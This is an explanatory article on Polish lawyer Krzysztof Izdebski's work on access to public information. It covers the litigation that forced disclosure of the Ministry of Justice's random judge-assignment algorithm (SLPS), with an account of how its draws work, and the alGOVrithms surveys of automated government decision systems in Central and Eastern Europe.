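# Krzysztof Izdebski: a Polish lawyer's work on freedom of information, public spending and government algorithms

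## Legal work on access to public information, 2007 to the mid-2010s

Krzysztof Izdebski is a Polish lawyer who has worked since 2007 on the right to obtain information from public bodies. This work led him to algorithms. When a ministry uses software to make part of a decision, as the Polish Ministry of Justice did in assigning judges to cases, anyone who wants to know how the software works has to request that information under the same law that covers contracts and invoices. Izdebski's published biographies call him a lawyer but don't name a degree or a university.

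### The right to public information

Article 61 of the 1997 Polish Constitution gives citizens the right to obtain information on what public authorities and people in public office do. The right also covers other bodies to the extent that they carry out public tasks and manage public property. It includes access to documents and entry to the sittings of elected bodies. An Act of 6 September 2001 sets out the procedure. Izdebski explained it in *Dostęp do informacji publicznej* (2016), a set of slides for a training session in Warsaw, citing court rulings for nearly every step.

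The constitution refers to citizens, but the Act extends the right to "everyone", which the Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, NSA) interpreted in 2009 as any human being or private-law entity. Applicants do not have to show a legal interest or give a reason, and they can apply by e-mail without an electronic signature. The Act lists only examples of the bodies that must answer, and the duty extends well beyond ministries and town halls. In 2014, for example, a regional court in Białystok treated a municipal company's spending on its president as public information.

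A typical request is short. In August 2024, for example, a person e-mailed the political party Polska 2050 to ask who had paid for a billboard campaign, what it cost, how many billboards went up and for how long, and to request copies of the contract and the invoice (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, 2026). The body that receives a request has 14 days to respond. If it needs longer, it must explain why and name a new date, no more than two months after the request. The information is free, apart from any extra cost of providing it in the form the person wants.

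If a public body would have to compile or analyse material to produce something new ("processed information"), it need only do so where the result is particularly important to the public interest. The NSA held in 2011 that the body must show that this condition is not met, and in July 2014 that it must consider a request made without any justification and assess the public interest itself. Courts have disagreed about what counts as compiling. A Warsaw court held in 2009 that blacking out names does not, while the NSA accepted in March 2015 that gathering a large enough number of simple facts can. In the 2015 judgment, the NSA also gave examples of requesters with a real chance of using such material for the public good, including a member of parliament on a legislative committee and an organisation able to run a citizens' bill, which puts an ordinary resident with a good question at some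 disadvantage.

A body that refuses a request must issue a formal decision with reasons. It can refuse only on statutory grounds that protect other people's rights, public order, security or an important economic interest of the state, and it usually cites privacy or business secrets. The requester has 14 days to appeal to a higher authority, or to ask for reconsideration, and can then complain to a regional administrative court. Often, though, the body issues no decision. It either stays silent or replies in an ordinary letter that the material requested is not public information, a tactic that Izdebski put under the heading "a chair is not a chair". The requester can then complain about inaction to the regional court without appealing first. Most court complaints in information cases are about inaction. In 2013 the regional courts received 2,462 of these, compared with 584 about formal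 acts such as refusals, according to the court statistics in Izdebski's *Międzynarodowe standardy jawności* (2016), his paper on international standards of openness.

Either side can appeal the regional court's judgment to the Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny (NSA). This happened with a request from Watchdog Poland, the organisation for which Izdebski had earlier worked, which reached the Minister of Justice on 7 August 2020. The organisation complained of inaction, and on 15 June 2021 the regional court in Warsaw ordered the minister to deal with the request within 14 days of receiving the final judgment and the file. The court did not consider the inaction a gross breach of the law. The minister appealed, and the NSA dismissed the appeal. The deadline for answering the request had been 14 days, but the first judgment alone took more than ten months. Even then, the minister did not have to release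 the information, because a formal refusal, open to new appeals, would also have satisfied the order. An NSA ruling does not always end a case either. On 13 March 2026 the court set aside a regional judgment in another information case against the Minister of Justice and sent the case back for a new hearing.

In principle, an official who unlawfully withholds public information risks a fine or up to a year in prison, but compliance was poor. In Cwalińska, Fischer and colleagues' *Prawo do informacji publicznej* (2014), a conference volume from the Ombudsman's office, the head of the Supreme Audit Office (NIK), Krzysztof Kwiatkowski, reported on an audit of 12 bodies in one region between 2007 and early 2010. Auditors found organisational failings in ten of the bodies. Some had their own statutes that let only Polish citizens request information, or let people see it only on the premises.

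### Watchdog Poland

Watchdog Poland (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska) is a non-governmental organisation that teaches people to use this right and gives them legal help when officials ignore it. It takes no money from the administration. Izdebski became a member in 2007 and remained an expert for its information-law portal until 2015. In 2016 he became programme director of an alliance called Fundament. According to Personal Democracy's *Krzysztof Izdebski*, an undated speaker note from his time as Watchdog Poland's legal consultant, he advised on access to public information and its re-use, drafted legal opinions, and represented the organisation and its clients in court. Re-use means putting public bodies' data to new purposes, and has had its own statute since 2016.

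By 2016, Watchdog Poland had counted about 9,000 pieces of advice and 500 court cases over thirteen years. There is no record of how many were Izdebski's, and his biographies don't attribute any specific case to him. His training slides cite rulings as case law, which doesn't show that he argued those cases.

The slides show what he taught people to ask for, and much of it concerned money. The Supreme Court held in November 2012 that a municipality could not withhold the names of private individuals it paid, or the amounts. The Supreme Administrative Court (NSA) took the same approach in February 2015, reasoning that such disclosure helps to counter nepotism. Other rulings in the slides gave the public access to contracts, winning bids and contractors' invoices.

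### The 2016 paper on standards of openness

From about 2012, officials, judges and academics in Poland pressed for changes to the 2001 Act. In a paper published by Watchdog Poland, Izdebski assessed their proposals against foreign law and international standards. He wrote that he did not intend a polemic, but he opposed most of the proposals. Some of the standards he used were not binding in Poland, notably the drafting principles of the campaign group Article 19 and a 2009 Council of Europe convention that Poland had not signed. His arguments from Article 61 carry more legal weight.

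Local governments and ministries generally complained about the hours that requests took, requesters whose purposes were unclear, and businesses using the Act for profit. Irena Kamińska, an administrative judge, made a more careful argument at the December 2013 conference recorded by Cwalińska and colleagues. She said that an office needs some room to work without public clamour, and that notes and half-formed ideas which do not express its official position should count as "internal documents" outside the Act. Judges deliberate in secret for the same reason. The Ombudsman, Irena Lipowicz, worried that officials who expect every note to reach the newspapers will stop writing notes and settle things orally, leaving prosecutors and auditors with nothing to read.

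The first proposal was a new definition of public information. The Association of Polish Counties called the existing one (any information on public matters) hopelessly vague and wanted clear rules on internal material such as records of staff meetings. Scholars at the Polish Academy of Sciences proposed to limit it to recorded information on the performance of public tasks or the management of public property. Izdebski objected that a narrower definition restricts the right without any of the safeguards that apply to restrictions. If a document falls outside the definition, the office need not weigh any interests or justify a refusal, and a court has little to review. His example was a draft amendment to the Constitutional Tribunal's own statute, which the Tribunal's president had declined to release. Since drafting legislation is not one of the Tribunal's tasks, the scholars' wording would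 have let its president argue that the draft was not public information.

He accepted that some drafts and internal papers deserve protection, but argued that it should come from an exception, with a test of harm and review by an independent body. Negotiators at the Council of Europe had taken the same approach when they dropped an exclusion for unfinished documents. Campaigners had warned them that a database is never finished, and Polish authorities had described their registers of contracts as working documents. An exception deals with Kamińska's point better than Lipowicz's, because an official deciding whether to write something down still cannot know how interests will later be weighed.

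At the same conference, Elżbieta Jarzęcka-Siwik, a speaker from the audit office, said she could not imagine administrative courts ordering the release of source code for systems that run an entire institution. Within a few years, Izdebski's next employer, the ePaństwo Foundation, was asking for such code.

The counties argued that even a minimal fee would protect offices from a flood of requests. The Academy's scholars proposed a milder scheme, with twenty free pages, then capped rates for copies, and no charge for officials' time. Izdebski found little to object to in the French model on which it seemed to draw, but he feared the British system. There, an authority can count search time at £25 an hour and refuse a request once the estimate passes £450 or £600, depending on the type of body. An office can therefore refuse a request because its own disorganised files would take too long to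 search. He also pointed out that nobody in Poland had measured what answering requests cost. This meant he could not show that the cost was small either, and he relied on an English example. Staffordshire County Council had publicised a bill of £31,700 over two years, against total spending of £975.6 million. The share is about 0.003 percent, though the paper prints it as 0.0003.

He most strongly opposed a proposal concerning "abuse" of the right. A research team led by Agnieszka Piskorz-Ryń defined abuse as using the right for purposes other than those the legislature created it for, which were openness, public trust and control of the authorities. Izdebski replied that the drafters of the 2001 Act had also meant the right to help people defend their other rights, and that commercial use was legitimate. The NSA had taken a similar view in December 2014, ruling that a woman in a civil dispute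 with an energy company kept her right to the company's documents even though she might use them against it.

To judge the likely effects, Izdebski looked at Britain, where authorities may refuse "vexatious" requests. In March 2015 forty police units used that power to refuse requests from BBC journalists about surveillance of journalists. In 2014 the British Information Commissioner sided with the authority in 110 of 131 appeals over such refusals. Slovenia has a similar rule, but its commissioner had found for the requester in 15 of 18 cases over ten years. Izdebski took the British figures as a sign that "vexatious" was being interpreted more and more broadly. They could also mean that British authorities mostly used the power on requests that deserved refusal.

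The standards he relied on helped him less here, because both Article 19's principles and the explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention allow refusals of plainly vexatious requests. He had a stronger argument from Polish practice. Offices already missed deadlines and overused the "processed information" rule, so they would probably overuse a rule against abuse as well. Piskorz-Ryń's own survey had also found that 65.9 percent of respondents reported meeting abuse, but most of them had met only one case in the past year. The dispute was still going on eight years after the paper, when Kłucińska, Dubiel and Rzekiecki (2024) again compared the idea of abuse with international standards and foreign law in *Nadużywanie prawa do informacji*.

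The Academy's scholars suggested that Poland consider tests of harm and public interest, and Izdebski agreed that the statute should require them. In the version he took from Article 19, an office that wants to refuse a request must first tie the information to a protected interest named in law, then assess how likely disclosure is to damage that interest, and finally ask whether the damage outweighs the public's interest in knowing. In Britain, the test led to the release of Prince Charles's letters to ministers, but it also kept papers on Saudi payments secret, because good relations with Saudi Arabia counted as a public interest too. Polish courts already derived a similar test from the constitutional rule of proportionality. Izdebski thought this was not enough because the rule mainly binds the legislature, so nothing guaranteed that an official citing tax secrecy, for example, would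 weigh the harm against the public interest.

The European Court of Human Rights later applied a test of this kind to Poland. In *Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska v. Polska* (2024), a case that Watchdog Poland brought after Izdebski had left, the court faulted a refusal because the state had not shown that the refusal served a legitimate aim or was necessary in a democratic society. Watchdog Poland had also asked for records of everyone entering and leaving the Constitutional Tribunal's building over a certain period, but the court found no interference with its rights on this point because the information was not "ready and available".

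The paper also criticises a "diplomatic secrecy" clause that the Foreign Ministry had promoted until work on it stopped in October 2014. The draft would have blocked public access to information on Poland's own cases before the Strasbourg court. Izdebski was lukewarm about a separate information commissioner, which many reformers favoured. He expected well over ten thousand cases a year and doubted that fewer complaints would reach the courts, since both sides could still sue.

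### Open government and anti-corruption work

Alongside his legal practice, Izdebski took part in several efforts to change how governments make decisions. He belonged to the Civic Legislative Forum, an informal group that pushed for more open and participatory lawmaking by the national government. He also represented Watchdog Poland in the Coalition for Open Government, which dealt with Poland's participation in the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative whose member governments commit to plans for greater openness. *Krzysztof Izdebski*, a speaker note for the POINT conference, lists him as a co-author of the coalition's report on Poland's progress. It is unclear from his biographies whether Poland has since joined the Partnership.

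Izdebski was the local researcher for Poland for the European Commission's report on corruption in the EU. He still held this role after moving to the ePaństwo Foundation, and a later POINT note gives his title as Local Research Correspondent. He also worked on a project to let residents submit their own draft resolutions to local councils, as citizens could already do with bills in the national parliament. The project was run by the Stefan Batory Foundation in Warsaw, where he later took a post.

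## The ePaństwo Foundation and the court case over the judge-assignment algorithm, 2017 to 2026

Izdebski joined the ePaństwo Foundation, which built websites and took ministries to court. Daniel Macyszyn founded it to monitor the Polish parliament. There was then no simple public source on what individual members did, so he created a portal called Sejmometr to provide one. The foundation later built other tools for access to public data and organised the Personal Democracy Forum for Central and Eastern Europe, according to the European AI Fund's *Interview with Magdalena Siwanowicz-Suska, Moje Państwo Foundation*. By September 2021 it had changed its name to the Moje Państwo ("My State") Foundation.

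Izdebski's biographies give no date for his move to the ePaństwo Foundation. A speaker note for the POINT conference, probably from 2017, lists him as a board member and policy director, and he was still policy director in 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019* (2019). He also represented the foundation on the board of TransparenCEE, a network it led where civic groups, programmers and media organisations from the region exchanged ideas. He also worked on how people who build software for public causes can cooperate with governments. The foundation researched and developed models for this cooperation, and he presented its experience at the civic technology conference TICTeC.

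In 2020 the legal daily Dziennik Gazeta Prawna named Izdebski one of the 50 most influential Polish lawyers, according to a later speaker note. Bird & Bird's *Tomasz Zalewski recognised as one of the most influential lawyers* quotes the newspaper as saying it was looking for people who do "spectacular work for a good cause".

ePaństwo did not start the Polish debate about government algorithms. Tarkowski, in *Poland*, a chapter of a 2019 survey by the research group AlgorithmWatch, gives the credit to the Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns against surveillance. In May 2014 the labour ministry had introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three categories on the basis of 24 questions, and the category determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases. In 2016 Panoptykon obtained details of the questionnaire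 and the scoring algorithm through a freedom-of-information request. So there was already a Polish example of this approach working when ePaństwo tried it on the Ministry of Justice.

### The request and the first judgment

Until the end of 2017, court staff numbered incoming cases and assigned them in sequence to judges on a list. If workloads became uneven, the head of the division changed the order (Pytlewska 2020). Lawmakers decided that this did not guarantee impartiality. On 1 January 2018 the justice ministry replaced this method with software called SLPS, short for System Losowego Przydziału Spraw (random case allocation system). The minister promised that the computer would be "blind like Themis", the Greek goddess of justice. The system assigns cases to judges across the country once a day.

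In *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland*, a case study by the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital-rights litigation, Izdebski recalled that many judges had long wanted a technical solution for assigning cases. But the government introduced this one while it was trying to undermine judicial independence, and he said the judges were as unhappy about it as the foundation was.

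In 2017, during trials of the system in three cities, ePaństwo and Watchdog Poland asked the ministry for details of the algorithm and for the source code. The algorithm is the sequence of steps for assigning a registered case to a judge, and the source code is the program text that carries out those steps. A ministry can publish the algorithm and keep the code secret, and Polish courts have treated the two separately.

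The ministry refused the request but explained in general terms how the system worked. It also pointed to safeguards: administrators had limited permissions, the appellate court in Gdańsk supervised the program, and the system logged every user's operations. Neither the explanation nor the safeguards allowed outsiders to check the system themselves.

ePaństwo went to court, and in September 2018 the regional administrative court in Warsaw dismissed its complaint. The court did not accept that the algorithm was public information. To judge from the NSA's later reply, the objection was that an algorithm is technical: it describes a piece of software rather than a public matter. This isn't an absurd position, since a ministry holds plenty of manuals and settings that reveal little about how it governs. But public bodies often use the "only technical" argument as an excuse, according to Magdalena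 Siwanowicz-Suska, the foundation's legal director. Joanna Mazur, in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, a legal commentary, thought the regional court had overlooked a problem of democratic control. The algorithm shaped who would judge a case, yet citizens, judges and members of parliament could not see it.

The software was also working badly at the time. In mid-2018 the ministry admitted that the software assigned cases unequally to some judges. The Supreme Audit Office later found that the project had not achieved its aim of random and even allocation by the end of the audit. Dariusz Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, wrote to parliament that the errors of the first year had been serious and had significantly affected the assignment of cases.

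### The appeal and the judgment of April 2021

ePaństwo appealed, with EUR 2,889 from the Digital Freedom Fund. It argued that the algorithm was public information and also relied on the right to a fair trial, because the system determines who hears a person's case. Outside court, the foundation took the issue to journalists and members of parliament and studied how other governments refused to release algorithms. Izdebski called the case "strategic for the larger region" and hoped it would set an example for colleagues abroad. In December 2020 Article 19, the campaign group whose principles he had used in his 2016 paper, submitted a supporting brief to the NSA, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*.

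The NSA ruled for the foundation on 19 April 2021 (III OSK 836/21). The court noted that a regulation set out the principles SLPS should follow and the criteria it should take into account, but did not explain how the application worked. Without the algorithm, nobody could check whether the software followed the regulation. The court held that the steps leading to the appointment of a judge are information about a procedure that directly affects the people whose cases are at stake. It attributed the use of a computer for this procedure "solely to technological progress". On this reasoning, the same steps would have been public information if a clerk had followed them with a paper list.

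Geburczyk (2022), in the approving commentary *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna*, explained that such an algorithm shows which data an authority processes, where the data come from, what parameters it applies and what operations it performs. This makes the judgment useful well beyond the courts. However, the judgment applies where the algorithm is closely tied to how the authority functions, so a ministry could still argue that a particular program lacks that tie.

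The NSA did not decide whether the ministry could release the algorithm, or in what form. It also did not rule on the source code, which it said was not part of the case. It issued another judgment on SLPS on 26 May 2022 (III OSK 1189/21). A regional court has since cited the two rulings together as the NSA's case law on the system's algorithm and source code.

Izdebski spoke for the foundation while the appeal was pending. By the time the foundation announced the result in *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (Moje Państwo Foundation, 2021), Siwanowicz-Suska was commenting on the case, and the announcement does not mention Izdebski. Neither the announcement nor the funder's case study names the person who drafted the request or argued in court. Izdebski can therefore fairly be credited with helping to lead and explain the case, but not with winning it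 as counsel.

### How SLPS draws a judge

In September 2021 the Polish Ministry of Justice published 46 pages of text and diagrams describing the algorithm. It has issued updated versions since, the first in October 2021 (*Dokumentacja analityczna*, 2021). The account below relies on the November 2025 version (*Dokumentacja analityczna*, 2025) and on the ministry's guide to the reports that SLPS produces after each draw, *Wyjaśnienie treści pełnego raportu z przydziału sprawy przez System Losowego Przydziału Spraw*.

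At each scheduled run, SLPS lists the waiting cases by court division and category and takes them in random order. For each case it draws a rapporteur, the judge who will handle the case and write the reasons for the final ruling. It proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the judges who can take part. They need a positive allocation indicator (their share of a full caseload) in that category, and normally drop out during an absence of four or more working days or if someone has excluded them from the draw.
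2. It ranks them by workload in that category, starting with the lowest.
3. It puts the first half of the list into a pool, rounding up, with a normal maximum of four judges.
4. It shuffles the pool and takes a number from a hardware random number generator. It divides the number by the size of the pool, and the remainder plus one gives the position of the judge who gets the case.

In a division with ten eligible judges, half would be five, but the cap limits the pool to the four with the lowest workloads. If the random number is 4,271, dividing it by four leaves a remainder of three, and the judge in position four gets the case. Each judge in the pool has a 25 percent chance of getting the case, however much their workloads differ, and the judge ranked fifth has no chance.

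After the draw, SLPS adds the cost of the case to the winner's workload. The ministry's guide gives the formula as

W = (1/E) × 252/(252 − M)

W is the cost of the case. E is the judge's allocation indicator as a decimal, so it is 1 for a full caseload and 0.5 for half a caseload. The number 252 is the assumed average number of working days in a year. M is the number of working days the judge was absent in the year before the draw, or since the judge began taking cases in that category, if that was later.

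For a judge with a full caseload and no absences, W is 1. For a judge with half a caseload who missed 42 days, 1/E is 2 and 252/210 is 1.2, so W is 2.4. Each case adds 2.4 to the second judge's workload, so that judge moves down the ranking faster and leaves the pool sooner. If nothing else changes, the second judge should receive roughly five cases for every twelve that go to the first.

The 2025 description adds some details. It multiplies this cost by a weight for the case itself. It also fixes the absence factor at 4 once a judge has missed 189 days, since the formula would otherwise climb steeply and break down at 252. (Confusingly, its "parameter E" means 1/E in the formula above.)

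Judges' chances are not always equal. If only two judges are eligible, SLPS normally enters the one with the lower workload twice, giving that judge a two-in-three chance. If only one is eligible, that judge gets the case without a draw. SLPS also has an option for judges who are building up a caseload. Under this option, such a judge who ranks first or second gets three of the four places in the pool, and so a 75 percent chance of getting the case.

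The random number therefore determines only the last step. People in the courts first enter allocation indicators, absences and exclusions, and a mistake or manipulation in that data could change which judge gets a case even if the generator worked perfectly.

### What the 46 pages did not settle

Jan Żankowski, an engineer whom the foundation asked to review the disclosure, made much the same point in 2021. He thought the public could fully trust SLPS only if the ministry also published the inputs, such as the list of judges and their allocation coefficients, and took its randomness from a source that outsiders could check. He suggested that day's lottery results or share prices. Publishing the source code alone would not be enough, he argued, because the ministry's computer might run a slightly different program, or someone might repeat a draw until the desired judge came up.

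Żankowski also asked who controlled a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw" and what a parameter called "HolidaysFrom" meant. Still, he thought a programmer could write a working version of the algorithm from the document.

Later ministry documents explain some of this. A local administrator operates the exclusion slider, and "HolidaysFrom" is one of the dates SLPS uses to decide how far back to count absences. The report on each draw lists the judges who took part and those left out, with the type of exclusion. It also shows the pool, the workloads and the random number, so anyone can redo the last calculation. But the number comes from the ministry's hardware, so a reader of the report cannot confirm that it was random or that it came from the first attempt. If the number came from a public lottery result instead, readers could at least check that it was random. They could also check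 that it came from the first attempt if the ministry had to name the lottery in advance.

In September 2021 the foundation's lawsuit for a report on all draws up to that point was still pending before the NSA. Since October 2024 the ministry has published bulk draw reports as open data. Its website also has a tool for finding a report by case number, as Dariusz Mazur (2025) told parliament in March 2025.

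He was answering a question about a politically sensitive draw. A rumour had spread that only one judge had taken part in the draw for a case concerning the Justice Fund. Within three days the regional court in Warsaw denied this and published the report on the draw of professional judges. The rumour had probably come from a second report, which covered only the draw of lay judges. Publishing the report helped answer the allegation quickly, but the court also confirmed that some judges had been left out of the draw because they were excluded or their new cases were paused. The report can show that a judge was excluded, but not whether the exclusion was justified.

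### The audit, three-judge panels and a new refusal

The ministry later commissioned a security audit of SLPS, due to end on 10 January 2026. It covered the source code, the configuration, the web application and the internal network. An auditor with access to the code can find faults that the published description would not reveal. But the public has to trust the auditor, and Mazur's letter to parliament about the audit did not promise to publish the results.

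The same letter listed nine faults found since 13 December 2023. The ministry called none of them critical, and most had no effect on the choice of rapporteur. One affected the distribution of cases, because SLPS wrongly left out absent judges when it divided up a judge's existing caseload. The ministry warned the courts and fixed the fault on 29 July 2025. It is also automating some of the manual data entry, but says court staff will always have to set some parameters.

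In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, announced a larger change to SLPS, which had been drawing all three members of three-judge panels. It would now draw only the rapporteur, and the head of the division would choose the other two under a procedure set by the court's president and reviewed by the court's board. Żurek said that random panels had left judges running between hearings and had delayed cases, according to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025). He also said, citing IT specialists, that one person in the ministry had been able to decide who got which case, but the published remarks include no evidence for this.

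The practical argument for the change is reasonable, but the change returns some of the discretion that SLPS was meant to remove. On a panel of three, the two chosen judges can outvote the one who was drawn. How much this matters will depend on how tightly each court's procedure limits the choice, so these procedures are now worth requesting too.

Access to the data behind a draw can still depend on who asks. In November 2025 a defendant in a criminal case asked the president of the regional court in Zamość how SLPS had assigned the judge in his appeal. He requested the values of E, M and W, the pool, the judge's position in it, the workload before the draw and the identities of the staff who had operated the system. The court president replied that the request did not concern public information because it was about the man's own case.

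On 3 February 2026, the regional administrative court in Lublin (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie) dismissed his complaint in case *II SAB/Lu 183/25*. The court agreed that SLPS reports and parameters are public information in principle. But it reasoned that he wanted the data for his own defence, that he could consult the draw report in the case file, and that using the Act for this purpose was an abuse of the right to information.

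Izdebski had opposed this idea of abuse in 2016, when reformers wanted to write it into the statute. The Lublin court did not need that change because it could cite a line of NSA rulings against using the Act in one's own case. The result is still awkward, since on the court's reasoning a stranger to the case could apparently have asked for figures that the defendant could not. A full draw report would give the defendant W, the pool, the positions and the workloads. The ministry's guide does not list the names of the staff who entered the data among the report's contents.

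## Surveys of automated government decisions in Central and Eastern Europe, 2018 to 2023

While the case over the judge-assignment algorithm was still in the courts, the ePaństwo Foundation began looking for other software that helped officials make decisions about citizens. Between November 2018 and April 2019 it worked with four partner organisations in six countries, according to CRTA's *alGOVrithms*, a page by the Serbian partner. The result was Škop's *alGOVrithms* (2019), a report Izdebski wrote with Michal Škop of the Czech group KohoVolit.eu and others. He then co-wrote and co-edited two more editions: Škop, Vincze and colleagues' *alGOVrithms 2.0* (2021) and *alGOVrithms 3.0* (2023).

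| Edition | Countries | Authors | Funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Czechia, Georgia, Hungary, Poland, Serbia, Slovakia | Michal Škop, Krzysztof Izdebski and others | International Visegrad Fund |
| 2021 | Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Poland | Škop, Orsolya Vincze, Art Alishani, Goce Arsovski, Izdebski | International Visegrad Fund |
| 2023 | Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, Poland | Škop, Vincze, Ariana Gjuli, Izdebski | International Visegrad Fund, South Korean foreign ministry |

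The governments of Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia finance the Visegrad Fund. The 2023 edition lists Izdebski at INPRIS, a Polish institute for law and society, and no longer at ePaństwo.

### Method and definition

In each country a researcher searched public material, sent freedom-of-information requests and interviewed experts and officials. For the 2021 edition the researchers all used the same questionnaire, which covered six topics: which systems existed, how each one worked, what rules governed it, who had built it and under what contract, who could see the algorithm, and who checked its accuracy or heard complaints. Each researcher decided which offices to approach, so a longer list of systems for one country may only reflect a wider search.

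Many replies were of little use. In the first survey, some offices answered only that they used computers and so surely used some algorithms. Hungary's media authority told the 2021 researchers that it had no automatic decision-making systems, although it ran one called IRIS, which recorded broadcasts and processed them to identify possible violations. Officials and researchers evidently meant different things by an automated decision.

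Škop and colleagues also changed their definition of "alGOVrithm". In 2021 they limited the term to automated "selection or filtering" that authorities use when they make decisions, with results that affect citizens' well-being directly or indirectly. In 2023 they dropped "selection or filtering", which let in more kinds of software. They also moved "directly or indirectly" to describe how authorities used the process, so its output now had to affect well-being directly. This narrower wording changed little in practice, because they wrote a few lines later that indirect influence also counted. One of their Polish cases was a school in Zduńska Wola where software analysed electricity use and was expected to check, for example, whether starting lessons half an hour earlier would save money. They described the software's effect on residents as indirect.

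### Four Polish systems

During the pandemic, Polish authorities used software to check companies' applications for state aid, according to the Polish Development Fund, which granted the aid. The Fund told the press that the software compared applicants' statements with data from the tax administration and the social insurance institution, and looked for oddities such as a sum too large for the number of employees. It said the software also checked whether the pandemic, rather than a failed investment, had caused a company's fall in turnover, and whether the company had spent the money on business expenses. Škop and colleagues could not find out how software would distinguish losses caused by the pandemic from those caused by a bad business plan. They also don't say whether a warning stopped a payment or only sent the file to an official.

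ePaństwo sent six questions to the Central Anticorruption Bureau. It asked who had built the system, how the authorities had chosen the contractor, what the contract contained, what the system cost, and who checked that it worked. It did not ask for the rules the software applied. The bureau refused to answer any of the questions, on the ground that the information was classified. Some secrecy about fraud checks makes sense, since applicants could otherwise adjust their figures, but it is hard to see how the price of the system would help them. The foundation complained to the regional administrative court in Warsaw and in March 2021 was waiting for a hearing date. The 2023 edition does not mention the outcome.

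More is known about the home quarantine app, which the startup TakeTask created with the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The law required people quarantined on suspicion of infection to install it. The user first completed a task at the declared address. The app then sent occasional notifications, each giving the user 20 minutes to take a selfie there while the app checked the phone's location. The software used the face and the coordinates to determine whether the right person was in the right place. It processed the person's name, phone number, address, photo, location and quarantine end date.

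People with impaired sight and those who declared that they had no suitable phone were exempt, though a false declaration was a crime. Hungary's similar app was voluntary, and the country encouraged people to use it by lowering their fines for breaking quarantine. The researchers give no figures for failed face matches or wrong locations in the Polish app, and they don't say who reviewed a missed task. According to media reports they cite, the app's security testing took three days.

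In the eastern town of Świdnik, officials wanted to find residents missing from waste declarations. The company RapidSoft won the contract through a government technology competition. Its application compared the declarations with records from the registry office, the social assistance centre, nurseries, kindergartens and schools. When officials first used it in 2019, they found more than 1,300 people who had not been in the system. Other towns, including Łęczna, then planned to adopt it. Škop and colleagues do not report how many of the matches were wrong or how a resident could dispute one.

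Gdynia's city website reported that 18 of the city's 138 surveillance cameras were detecting gatherings during the pandemic, and the researchers traced the software to a company called Toolpoox. In response to an information request, the city said that it did not use that program and that its Bosch cameras had built-in video analytics. The researchers concluded that the city had apparently never introduced the system. But the city had ruled out only the Toolpoox program, so the cameras' built-in software may have been detecting crowds.

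### What the surveys found, and how far the findings reach

The 2019 and 2021 researchers found no comprehensive legal framework for automated decisions in any country. Hungary came closest, with a law that since 2016 has allowed a decision without human involvement if a statute or decree permits it, the authority has all the data, the decision requires no discretion and there is no opposing party. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions based solely on automated processing. According to IDFI's *alGOVrithms* (2019), a summary from the Georgian partner, this right seemed irrelevant to most of the systems because a person was still involved or the system did not directly affect the citizen.

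Officials often depended on the companies that supplied their software. In Prague, more than 60 devices measured drivers' speed and produced about 300,000 fines a year. The city could not change the system without the supplier, which owned the code. Slovakia's judicial council told the 2019 researchers that it did not have the source code for its own tool. After trouble with outside developers, however, Kosovo's tax administration built its own system for choosing which businesses to inspect. It used the system, which was no more open to the public than Prague's, to select over 70 percent of inspection cases.

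Outside audits were rare. In 2019 the researchers found only one, of Serbia's system for assigning judges, which the EU audited as its donor. By 2023 they had also found that a Norwegian judicial body monitored Kosovo's court system. They noted that Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined such systems only occasionally.

The most serious abuse described in the three editions took place in North Macedonia, which had introduced a program to assign court cases automatically. A justice ministry inspection later found that court presidents had assigned cases by hand. A court sentenced the former president of the Skopje criminal court to three and a half years in prison over about 50 cases. Auditing the software alone or publishing its source code would not have revealed the abuse, because people got round the program.

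The reports are collections of cases, so they cannot show how common such systems are. They listed nine systems for Hungary and four for Poland in 2021, and three for Poland in 2023. Škop and colleagues called their list "by no means" exhaustive and said they had found systems mainly through procurement notices and promotional material, which favour software that an office has recently bought or is proud of. The Polish digital affairs minister told them that he kept no list of decision-support programs in public bodies, even as a working document, and did not know whether anyone recorded the harm these programs caused.

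This also weakens the authors' 2023 statement that they had seen no spike in use over the previous two years, since they had no reliable way to detect one. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* gives them some outside support for the period before. It found no major developments in Poland's use of automated decisions in 2019, though the policy debate and case law had advanced.

The reports also can't show how often the systems make mistakes, because the authors didn't test any of them on real cases. In 2023 they assumed that the early errors in Poland's judge-assignment software had been fixed, since nobody had reported problems with draws for two years, but the justice ministry has since found further faults in it.

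The definition is also broad enough to include weather warnings in Czechia and a Kosovo program that passes IT requests to the right department, which few people would call automated government. The reason for this breadth is that most of the systems that affected people's rights in 2021 used simple rules, and a law written only for artificial intelligence would miss them. The Świdnik tool, for example, compared lists, and a resident it wrongly flagged would be no better off for knowing that it contained no AI. That is a good reason to include simple software, but rules this broad would need some way of sorting systems by the harm they can do, so that a weather warning isn't treated like a frozen bank account.

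### Izdebski on discrimination and responsibility

Izdebski addressed that sorting problem in *Preventing the potential discriminatory effects of the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), a policy brief for the Council of Europe. The brief grew out of a webinar he led that September for the Council's Intercultural Cities programme. He compared an algorithm to a recipe, where one mistake in preparation can spoil the dish, and cited New Zealand's government charter for the point that very simple algorithms can do as much harm as complex ones. The charter includes a risk matrix, which an office should apply before starting a longer assessment.

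Much of the brief, following the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, explains how software can discriminate without anyone intending it to. An organisation may define its goal badly, for example by counting only punctual staff as "good" employees. It may train a system on past decisions that were biased, or on data that over-represents one group. It may choose characteristics that put some people at a disadvantage, or use a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that stands in for something else. For example, a Belgian energy supplier refused customers, including those who could easily pay, because they lived in a postcode where many people paid late. An organisation can also use such methods to discriminate on purpose.

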